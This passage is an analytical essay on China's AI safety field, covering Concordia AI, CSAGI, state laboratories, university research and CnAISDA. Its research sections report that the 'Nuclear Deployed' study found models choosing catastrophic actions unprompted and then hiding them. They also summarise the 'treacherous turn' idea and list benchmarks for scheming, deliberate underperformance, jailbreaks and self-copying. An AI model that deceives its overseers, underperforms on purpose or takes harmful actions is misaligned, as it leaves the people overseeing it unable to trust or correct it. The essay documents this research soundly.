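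Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of EA, has used the example of a small child in China whom passers-by left lying in the road. A commenter under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* thought that most Chinese people would sympathise with the passers-by. That need not mean indifference to the child, since fear of a lawsuit explains much of the reluctance to help. In 2007 a Nanjing court made a man named Peng Yu pay part of the medical costs of an elderly woman he had taken to hospital, partly because it reasoned that he would hardly have helped so much if he had not knocked her over. Officials later said that he had admitted to a collision, but by then the case had become a popular warning against getting involved. In 2017 China changed its civil law to protect people who give emergency help. Fear of being sued has little bearing on whether anyone would join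 a reading group or give money online.

### Whether giving looks naive

Lao Mein was blunter about volunteering. "We hold volunteering in contempt," he wrote, arguing that people whose time was worth anything would not give it away. He said donating looked naive too. He had lived comfortably enough on $12,000 a year, and his whole family had once managed on a fraction of that, so he saw no reason to give his earnings to people who were better off than his family had been.

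People in EA partly agree with him. As one commenter replied, they also tend to think that volunteering at a local charity is naive, and they usually recommend earning money or doing skilled, paid work for an important cause. His point about poverty is also an objection to giving to people who are not very poor, and EA's global health charities mostly help people in other countries who live on far less than $12,000 a year. A Chinese donor might still prefer to help at home, as donors in most countries do.

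The usual evidence for low Chinese generosity is the World Giving Index, compiled by the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity. It is based on a survey that asks people whether, in the past month, they have helped a stranger, given money to a charity or volunteered for an organisation. China came last of 126 countries in the 2019 edition, which covered ten years of data, but has ranked much higher in later editions. The index doesn't measure how much people give or count help to relatives, which matters in China because families there pay for much that charities or the state provide elsewhere.

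A bigger problem is that the index doesn't predict interest in EA. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Indonesia regularly ranks near the top. Yet EA Indonesia, which started in October 2022 after an earlier attempt failed, claimed only a little over 40 members in a country of 270 million and had no university group. Infrequent giving is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of an EA movement in China.

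Figures from inside China look quite different, though they are also hard to interpret. The national volunteer register has more than 200 million names, but schools, employers and Party branches sign people up, and many of those registered may do little. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, holds an annual online charity drive that has attracted tens of millions of donations in a single year. Many are tiny, and some people give because a colleague or a child's teacher has asked. Still, many people are doing something that Lao Mein described as childish. The Gates Foundation writes in *Advancing philanthropic development and collaboration* that Chinese philanthropy has grown quickly but that the country still needs to foster a culture of giving.

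Few people who see an online appeal in China go on to donate, and experiments by Zhao, Mo and Ma (2024) hint at why. In *互联网“捐赠箱”效应* (roughly, "the internet donation-box effect"), they ran one experiment on a mock fundraising platform and five more under controlled conditions, letting some participants put a cause into a "donation box" before deciding whether to donate. This easier first step made people more willing to donate, apparently because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier choice. The effect was weaker in people who cared less about consistency. Such a small step would probably not sway people who despised charity, so at least some Chinese non-donors seem to be hesitant rather than hostile.

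The commenter who had given an interview to a Chinese magazine knew many young people who believed in altruism and tried to do good, and pointed out that most people everywhere think little about such things. This commenter no longer lived in China and may have known an unusual set of people, but so may Lao Mein. EA has never needed the approval of the average person. It grew in Britain and the United States from a small minority of students and graduates, and was far from mainstream there even in the late 2010s.

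Some Chinese philanthropists already promote ideas close to EA's under other names. China Effective Philanthropy Multiplier's *Scaling Up Social Innovation* describes a platform that selects charitable programmes with practical evidence of success, then gives them money, training and partners so that they can expand across the country. The approach resembles EA's, but spreading good programmes within China is a narrower aim than asking which cause in the world most needs the money. The word "effective" appears only in the English name. The Chinese name, the *hao gongyi* platform, means something like "good public benefit".

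### Whether AI safety should drop the association

Even if Lao Mein is right about altruism, his advice about AI safety follows only if Chinese people connect the two, and his own account suggests that most do not. He wrote that AI safety wasn't even a strange idea in China, and that people were generally receptive before they forgot about it. He worried that the few people promoting it, who came from EA, would put others off by their manner. For example, he believed that some in EA would hire people for safety research only if they were sure never to work on making AI more capable, and said that Chinese researchers found this repugnant. An organisation could drop that requirement immediately, whether or not it called itself EA.

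Chinese commenters elsewhere on LessWrong disagreed about which part of EA would put people off. One thought that people would avoid its stranger interests, such as mind uploading and life extension, but would respond to a conservative case for the survival of the human species. Another answered that uploading and life extension were much easier to sell than ending factory farming, and that altruism was the embarrassing part. They agreed that one can argue for AI safety in China without any of these ideas.

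The Shanghai fellowship suggests a more practical reason for leaving out the name. The club committee said it was concerned about foreign influence, and none of its members is reported to have objected to altruism. An AI safety group with funders and advisers in Oxford or San Francisco would face the same suspicion under any name, so rebranding would help only if the group also had local staff, local money or a Chinese host institution. The Beijing professor who studies alignment and has never heard colleagues discuss p(doom) has no association with EA to drop. Lao Mein's advice matters mainly to the few independent organisations that were founded by people with ties to EA and now need to work with Chinese officials and laboratories.

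## Concordia AI and the other independent organisations

This section counts an organisation as independent if it exists mainly for AI safety and is not part of a university, a company or a state body. Mainland China has very few such organisations, and Concordia AI is by far the best known. CSAGI, a small technical group funded by its founder, also qualified in 2023. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance exists mainly for AI safety but probably does not qualify, because it appears to owe its existence to the city's government.

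Independent organisations matter more than their size suggests because AI safety is all they work on. A university laboratory can stop working on safety and continue with the same professor and much the same students.

### Brian Tse's route to Beijing

Brian Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a short biography on the website of a Singapore conference on AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, he didn't mention banking and began his story about ten years earlier, with Tsinghua University and deep learning hardware. The success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, got him interested in how societies should govern AI.

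That interest took him to Britain, where he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group founded at Oxford University. He studied how governments had handled earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, and presented his work at DeepMind in London. He also advised the Partnership on AI, an American body that brings together technology companies, charities and academics. Around 2019 he consulted for OpenAI on the release of early language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse.

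Tse then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia AI "around that time", probably in 2019 or 2020, since the academy published its Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. He kept his Western ties, and SCAI still listed him as an affiliate of the Oxford-born centre in April 2025. When Lao Mein complained in 2023 that China lacked people who could deal with both sides, Tse had been doing so for several years.

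### Legal form, money and staff

In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI describes itself as a certified social enterprise and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. China has no separate legal form for social enterprises. Local governments and private bodies certify them, and most are registered as ordinary companies. The label is therefore more a guide to an organisation's purpose than to its ownership or disclosure duties.

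The same document says that no government or political group funds Concordia AI, and that the organisation has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It doesn't name the companies or say how much they paid. It also doesn't say that fees are the only income, so foundations or private donors may contribute too. Concordia AI volunteered this information as a possible conflict of interest and said that no payment from these companies was related to the report. Many small organisations disclose less, but these details don't show whether Concordia AI could survive losing one large client.

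It publishes no headcount there either. Bylines from 2024 to 2026 give five names: Tse, Kwan Yee Ng, Jason Zhou, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad. The real number must be higher, because Concordia AI also tests dozens of AI models and organises conferences, and it was hiring in autumn 2025. A staff of 10 to 30 would fit its output, but this is a guess. Ng oversees the international work, and The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the organisation as based in both Beijing and Singapore. Some of the staff may therefore live outside the mainland.

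The newsletter's schedule suggests that these people once had more work than they could keep up with. In 2024 Concordia AI called it fortnightly. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered three months, partly because staff had been busy with the AI summit in Paris, and Concordia AI promised to return to a monthly schedule. In September and October 2026 the newsletter was again coming out about every two weeks, with Wagner's name on every issue and Lindblad's on most. Concordia AI is still active and has probably grown.

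### From field-building to standards and testing

Lao Mein wrote in April 2023 that Concordia AI did only field-building, which was roughly how it looked at the time. Concordia co-hosted the Beijing academy's forum on safety and alignment that June, and organised what it calls the first AI safety and alignment fellowship in China.

Concordia AI's descriptions of its work have changed since then. In 2024 it listed three areas: advising on Chinese AI safety and governance, technical field-building in China, and international cooperation. When Tse described three areas to The Cognitive Revolution a year and a half later, he again included advising and international cooperation, but replaced field-building with direct work with leading AI laboratories and companies on their safety frameworks and practices. Concordia AI continued to hold forums, but its founder no longer presented training newcomers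 as one of its main jobs.

Concordia AI's policy work depends on committee seats. By 2024 it had become deputy chief expert of a safety governance committee in China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies and research institutes. Tse says that it also takes part in the committees that write national standards and gives expert advice to government bodies. When the interviewer suggested that Concordia AI might be the Chinese equivalent of FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit that also runs international meetings, Tse agreed that the two had much in common but said that Concordia AI's work on national policy and standards might be a difference.

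Concordia AI wrote in its 2024 report that several industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI *anquan*, but that these dealt mainly with content and data security, not frontier safety. The associations presumably included the alliance on whose committee Concordia AI sits. This suggests that in 2024 the seat let Concordia AI express its views but gave it little influence.

In 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing the severe risks of general-purpose AI, which Concordia AI calls China's first comprehensive one. The framework sets two limits for each kind of risk. The "yellow line" is an early warning. If a model crosses it, the developer should strengthen the model's protections and control who can use it. The "red line" marks an intolerable level of danger, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. Models below both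 lines can go into ordinary use, with continued monitoring.

Concordia AI's staff also contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to models that copy themselves without permission. No model crossed a red line, but some crossed yellow ones. This was only partly reassuring, since the result depends on where the lines were drawn. AI45Lab, which publishes the framework and its test reports online, has since released version F1.5, whose risk areas include scheming, meaning dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance in tests. No law obliges Chinese companies to follow the framework, so its effect depends on whether developers outside Shanghai AI Lab choose to use it.

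### How the monitoring platform tests models

Concordia AI runs its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to compare models from different developers over time. Developers already publish tests of their own models, but they choose different tests, and outsiders seldom check the results. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It dealt with the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. Concordia AI summarised the report on LessWrong in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

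The method uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure what a model could do if it helped an attacker. CyBench, for example, tests whether a model can break into practice systems and find hidden strings of text. Others measure whether a model behaves safely, for example by counting how often it refuses harmful requests. The platform turns the results into a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and reports a Risk Index for each of the four areas. The GPT and Claude families were among the most capable but had consistently low Risk Indexes because their safeguards held up better.

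The SOSBench-Bio benchmark measures the share of harmful biology requests that each model refuses. 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. The published percentages of models are all multiples of five, which suggests that about 20 models were tested. If so, three models had strong safeguards on this test and seven had almost none.

Models did better on a second biological benchmark, SciKnowEval, where 40% of them refused more than 80% of harmful requests and 35% refused fewer than half. With 20 models, that would mean eight were well guarded, compared with three on the first benchmark. Many models were poorly protected on both tests, but the number of well-protected models differed enough that neither figure deserves much weight alone.

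Refusals are also an incomplete measure of safety. A model may refuse a plain request but comply when a user disguises it. The platform's benchmark of 31 such tricks, known as jailbreaks, is meant to account for this, and 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 on it. Open-weight models, which include most leading Chinese ones, pose a harder problem because anyone can download them and retrain them to stop refusing. The first report found open-weight models about as safe as closed ones except in biology, where they scored notably lower, but its refusal tests covered models only as their developers released them, not after someone had removed the safeguards.

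Loss of control is the hardest of the four dangers to test. Concordia AI relies partly on a test of honesty, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions to the people overseeing it. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is worth measuring, but a model that tells the truth in a test could still act dangerously when working on its own.

The first report's headline trends are one-year rises in the "cumulative maximum" Risk Index: 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A cumulative maximum is the highest value that any model has reached so far, so it can never fall, and one reckless release can raise it even if every other developer has improved. It is useful for assessing the worst model available to an attacker, but is a poor guide to the typical one.

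Some later findings were more alarming. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of its testing platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models became far more capable that year, which could explain some of the rise, but version 2.0 may also use new tests or weightings. The indices can be compared across versions only if the older models were rescored in the same way.

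### Shanghai and San Francisco

Concordia AI has used the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, to present safety to people who come for other reasons. It hosted a forum on AI safety and governance there in July 2025 (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). Premier Li Qiang opened the conference that year, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026. Speakers at Concordia AI's 2026 forum included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. They discussed open-weight models, AI systems that improve themselves, and global governance.

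Very few organisations of this size anywhere could assemble such a panel, which is some indication of how far Tse and his colleagues have come since 2023. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the Chinese field, because a famous foreign guest can fill a hall in Shanghai without anyone in the audience changing what they work on.

Concordia AI also reports on China to audiences abroad. Tse handed out its first report at the British AI safety summit in 2023, and his staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that Bengio chairs, lists Ng as a contributor.

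In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the local site SFist, summarised Politico's report of the visit. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and events around the United Nations General Assembly. Tse and Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful AI. According to Ng, the Americans particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.

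Concordia AI can give an informed opinion on those questions, but it cannot speak for Beijing or DeepSeek. OpenAI's staff may well have left with a better understanding of Chinese researchers than of the officials who would have to approve a slowdown. But it is hard to think of another independent group in mainland China that could have made the same trip.

### CSAGI and the money that did not arrive

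CSAGI was the alignment group that Lao Mein mentioned in his first post. In the comments, he named Zhu Xiaohu as its founder. A member of the group then commented that it was working on the "ontological crisis" problem using model theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies how formal statements relate to the structures they describe.

An ontological crisis happens when an AI system's goal refers to things in its picture of the world, and the system then adopts a better picture that doesn't include them. Suppose a system has the goal of keeping a lamp on, and its picture of the world has only two states, on and off. It later learns that there are three: off, dim and bright. The goal no longer determines what the system should do, because there is no state called "on".

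Lao Mein recalled Zhu mentioning bisimulation, which offers one way to repair such a goal. Two descriptions of a system are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that every step in one description has a matching step in the other, leading to another matching pair. For example, a new description of a lamp might replace "on" with "dim" and "bright". Flipping the switch turns a dim or bright lamp off and makes an unlit lamp dim, and a dim lamp left alone warms up and becomes bright. Every step still matches if dim and bright are both paired with the old "on", so the system can keep its goal by treating both as "on". In the old description, a lamp that was on stayed on when left alone, so if a dim lamp turns out to go out by itself sometimes, the pairing fails and somebody has to decide what the goal should have meant.

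Real AI systems don't store their goals as lists of states, so this mathematics is far from applying to a chatbot. The problem is still a reasonable one to study. It belongs to an older, more theoretical tradition of alignment research that grew up around Yudkowsky's circle, and the member of CSAGI contrasted that tradition with what the main Chinese laboratories and companies were doing. Work on the problem would have been hard to fund as ordinary computer science.

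In spring 2023 the group said on an American website that lack of money and limited "intellectual resources" had slowed it down, and that it would share its work when ready. Another commenter asked whether it had approached China's small EA community, some of whose members had apparently said they would be interested in funding it.

This fits Lao Mein's complaint about missing intermediaries, perhaps too neatly. CSAGI's website had been down for some time, and the group offered no results in the discussion. A careful donor who heard of it would have had little to judge except the founder's description of the problem. The claim that funding was offered is also second-hand. It would be unfair to conclude either that EA donors neglected good research or that the research wasn't worth funding.

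Zhu is the only member named in the discussion, and there is no indication of how many others there were. No public evidence from 2026 shows that the group is active. It may have dissolved, or Zhu may still be working on the problem in his spare time.

### The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

The Beijing institute appears to be the laboratory that Beijing's local government set up in September 2024. Its dean is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has long written about AI ethics. Official support has given the institute a standing from the start that CSAGI never had, but it also means that the institute is independent only in the sense that safety and governance are its main business.

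It was still active in July 2026, at least in public debate. On 15 July, Zeng spoke as its dean at a Beijing seminar on the risks of frontier AI, according to *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. He said that rich countries were much better prepared for AI risks than others, and that the United Nations was the right central platform for governing them. Both views are close to what Chinese diplomats say.

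A speech by the dean doesn't show how many researchers the institute employs or whether they have other jobs. Since Zeng has a post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, some of his colleagues at the institute may well have one there too. If most of them do, the institute adds a name and a platform to Chinese AI safety but few new positions.

### Relying on one organisation

Concordia AI holds forums for AI safety researchers in China, reports on the field to foreigners and counts its papers. Each activity helps with the others. Researchers who speak at its forums can tell its analysts what they are working on, and staff at foreign laboratories who have read its reports are more likely to accept an invitation to Shanghai. Concordia AI says, surely rightly, that its position helps it to understand the field.

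Concordia AI's newsletter, forum and paper counts all reflect the judgement of the same few people about who matters and what counts as safety. They therefore can't be used to confirm one another, though a reader may take them for three independent sources. A researcher in Chengdu or Wuhan who publishes only in Chinese and knows nobody at Concordia AI could easily be missing from all of them.

Foreign coverage often relies on Tse. The Reuters report in The Standard quotes him on how far Chinese and American experts agree, and he is its source for the claim that a planned Chinese standard on AI agents would be the first of its kind in the world. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said in 2025 that he had never been to China and would have to get his impressions from Tse "second hand". He then drew a large conclusion from the interview, that anyone who uses China as an excuse for reckless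 development should have to prove their case.

Tse has reasons to give an encouraging account. He argues in public that China takes AI safety seriously, his organisation needs the goodwill of Chinese officials and companies, and foreign partners would have less use for it if there were nothing to report. Concordia AI also advises AI companies while it tests and ranks models, which could tempt it to favour its clients. Many countries restrict accountants from auditing firms they advise for the same reason.

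There is some evidence that Concordia AI resists the pressure to flatter its hosts. Its first monitoring report ranked two American model families, GPT and Claude, ahead on safety, and singled out the Chinese company Tencent's Hunyuan models for a steep rise in biological risk. The 2024 report warned that polls of Chinese opinion on AI were of poor quality, although some of them supported its argument that the public worries about extreme risks. Criticism that Concordia AI never writes down is harder to detect, particularly criticism of government policy, where a mistake could lead to the loss of its committee seats or worse.

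Small discrepancies in Concordia AI's figures are hard to resolve without a second count. In autumn 2025 Tse said that Concordia AI had documented around 31 safety research groups in China, including some in Hong Kong, but the July 2026 edition lists 28. The number of papers rose in between, so a stricter counting rule seems more likely than a shrinking field. An outsider with Concordia AI's list of papers could probably find the cause in a few weeks, and could also test how much the totals change under a narrower definition of safety.

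The claim that influential people in China take AI safety seriously has some support from outside Concordia AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment argue that senior Chinese figures helped make the subject a respectable policy concern by attending the 2023 British summit and signing an international statement on extinction risk. The researchers give most of the credit to individual scientists and the state, and their argument doesn't depend on anyone's count of papers.

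## Researchers in universities, state-backed laboratories and companies

University professors, their students and the staff of a few state-backed laboratories do most of the AI safety research in mainland China. Universities host 20 of the 28 groups in Concordia AI's 2026 count. Some of these researchers work with Concordia AI, but most have no known tie to EA. A few were thinking about the dangers of advanced AI before Concordia AI existed.

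### Chinese writing on advanced AI before 2023

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), published an article in 2015 on whether people could build a "superbrain". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that he saw no fundamental obstacle, since machines could run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humans, but admitted he might be too optimistic.

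Six years later Huang and six colleagues published the best-known early Chinese article on the subject. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded the work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent task. The article lists three sources of danger: people cannot explain what a model is doing, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a system with a consciousness of its own might escape control.

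They also explained that testing might not help, because an AGI could choose different strategies for different situations, so good behaviour in early tests would not show that it would behave well later. They used the term "treacherous turn", which describes a system that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. The term comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that persuaded many people in EA to worry about AI.

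Liu and colleagues also took from Bostrom four ways of giving such a system acceptable motives. Developers could write down its rules or goals directly, limit its ambitions, start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or give it a procedure for working out what it ought to value. They saw problems with these methods. For example, a system whose goal was to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles without making them happier.

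In 2022 jskatt asked on the EA Forum, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* A research analyst at Concordia replied that the 2021 article by Huang and Gao Wen summarised approaches to alignment from Bostrom's book, and that both sat on a committee advising the government on AI strategy. But the analyst said that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability rather than on how to specify a system's goals.

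The article is better evidence of awareness of AGI safety than of research on it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it meandering and sometimes confused. The article proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that recreating human values like this would be extremely difficult. It also says that Chinese academics and companies paid too little attention to AGI safety. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI later helped translate the article into English, so in this case people with ties to Western AI safety helped bring Chinese ideas to readers abroad.

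In *人工智能风险研究* (roughly, "Research on the risks of AI", 2020), Wang Yanyu also called on Chinese academics to build a specialised field for studying AI risks and how to govern them. Wang, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, considered both present harms and the future risks of "strong AI", and doubted that ethical rules and company self-regulation could contain either.

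### Chinese names on international statements

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), the more than 370 signatories at the launch included three Chinese experts, less than 1% of the total. They were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

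The Center's own list also includes Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Alvin Wang Graylin, then China president of the Taiwanese company HTC. So the total is three, four or five, depending on the date and who counts as Chinese.

Some of these people did more than sign a one-sentence statement. Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council and warned of possible extinction. Ya-Qin Zhang helped to convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists his co-conveners as Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

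Zhang and Yao also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned in the journal Science that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Another co-author was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him among the signatories of the dialogues' statements.

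EA money supported some of the organisations that gave Chinese scientists an opportunity to speak. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, had made grants to the Center for AI Safety and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. These grants are not evidence of where the scientists got their views.

### The state-backed institutions

Safety is only part of the work at the four state-backed institutions that ChinaTalk singles out: Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards.

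Shanghai AI Lab does the most safety research. It accounts for roughly one in ten of the Chinese safety papers in Concordia AI's database, which would be about six a month at the April 2026 rate. There is no published figure for how much of the lab's own work is on safety. In 2026 the lab released a safety platform called Shu'an.

Even work that the lab labels as safety can be hard to distinguish from ordinary development. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken of moving from making AI safe to making safe AI, and calls the lab's SafeWork research his main effort to do so. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that SafeWork-R1, a key model from this research, was trained in much the same way as other leading language models. Other SafeWork projects deal with hallucinations and the efficient use of computing power. The essay still credits the lab with much of China's best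 work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

BAAI matters more for its meetings than for its research. It was one of the first Chinese organisations to develop large language models but, according to the essay, has not produced much safety research. Huang has nevertheless called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development. At BAAI's June 2024 conference, several Chinese speakers on a panel welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it. Ordinary conversation is still legal, but some American researchers will probably avoid contact with it.

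CAICT tests models and sets benchmarks. Its first AI safety benchmark, released in 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, version 2.0 in February 2026 added frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, as well as tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

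CAICT has yet to show that it will run all of these tests. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than its original benchmark was meant to cover. Its first results of 2026 were for agents that run on devices such as phones. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For the first half of 2026, CAICT announced test categories that covered only part of the new benchmark.

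TC260 has written about frontier risks since at least 2024. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* distinguishes between risks in the technology itself and risks in how it is used, and sets out technical and managerial measures against both. In March 2026 the committee set up WG9, a working group on AI safety. Before that, a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing did most of this work.

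WG9's leadership reflects both meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". Zhou Bowen chairs it, and one of his four vice-chairs, Wei Kai, comes from CAICT. The others come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. At the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The committee's priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents, but also personal data and chatbots that imitate people. The group may influence Chinese developers more than research papers will, but ChinaTalk notes that it offers very few positions, and most people who take part probably have another employer.

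### University groups and what they publish

Tsinghua has the largest concentration of AI safety researchers. Yao leads its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Xue leads an institute on the international governance of AI, and Huang Minlie's group works on the safety of language models. These groups are in different parts of the university, and a student in one may know little about the others. Peking University's best-known contribution is a long survey of alignment methods that Yang Yaodong's group led in 2023. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University often publish with Shanghai AI Lab.

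*Nuclear Deployed* (2025), a paper from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, is a good example of research that resembles Western AI safety work. Its senior author is Xu Wei, vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua. The paper examines whether a language model making decisions by itself would choose a catastrophic action without being asked to do harm.

They put models into invented crises, such as wars and pandemics, in which being helpful, avoiding harm and telling the truth conflicted. For example, a model might have orders to end a war quickly and be able to do so with a weapon that would kill a great many people. If it used the weapon, it could then admit this to its superiors or hide it.

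The researchers ran 14,400 of these simulations on 12 leading models. Concordia AI reports that many models chose the harmful action unprompted and then tried to cover it up. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous and more likely to deceive, which is worrying because developers are trying to improve reasoning.

The models were acting in a story and might act differently with real weapons or a real hospital. The researchers also built the crises to bring out this conflict, so the frequency of bad choices is not an estimate of how often a deployed system would make them. The comparison between models is more useful because all of them faced the same kind of test.

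Other groups study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In March 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social network company Xiaohongshu tested a method called recursive self-critiquing. One system answers a question, another criticises the answer, and a third criticises the criticism. A person who cannot judge the original answer may still be able to judge the last step. In the experiments, people often judged critiques of critiques more easily and accurately, but current AI models did poorly at criticising their own work in this way. Christiano and others in the American alignment community had worked on closely related ideas for years, but neither the academy nor Xiaohongshu is an EA organisation.

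Philosophers write about these dangers too. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, compared what philosophers, social scientists and natural scientists mean by the dangers of superintelligence, and assessed several proposed solutions. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"; Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report for a forum at the World AI Conference, credits a dozen writers. Lao Mein and Concordia AI's counters would have left these people out too, though most of them may spend little time on the subject.

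### How CnAISDA came about

Chinese scientists began to want a national AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed people involved, describe a period of competition. In June 2024 Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". After the Party leadership called for AI safety oversight that July, several groups seemed to be bidding for the national role, new institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

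CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members: BAAI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Singer and colleagues were surprised by the last, which is under the industry ministry and has little connection to AI. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

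CnAISDA had no announced director. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, was its main public champion, although its website did not mention her. Yao and Xue were the other leading figures. The association used a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai, Xu Wei and Zeng also appeared on its website. Largely the same people are involved in each part of China's official AI safety work.

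Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a network because it connects institutions that remain separate. They say China chose this form mainly because it spared the government from choosing one of several competing institutions and gave foreign safety institutes a single point of contact. Members could still test models under their own names, but CnAISDA itself did no testing. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with a budget of £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which makes sense because its main job was to communicate with foreigners.

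The association's official status was vague at first. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same researchers in AI Frontiers, reported that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, had publicly confirmed government backing. The researchers thought that the government wanted a seat in international discussions more than it feared a catastrophe, but that the scientists involved were sincerely worried. The scientists may have got their association partly because it also suited the diplomats.

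### Safety staff at Chinese developers

Chinese AI companies employ people to test their models, but few say how many, or how much of the work concerns dangerous capabilities. CAICT asked the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments to report on the structure of their safety teams by March 2025. At the World AI Conference that July, companies repeated the commitments in slightly expanded form under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent.

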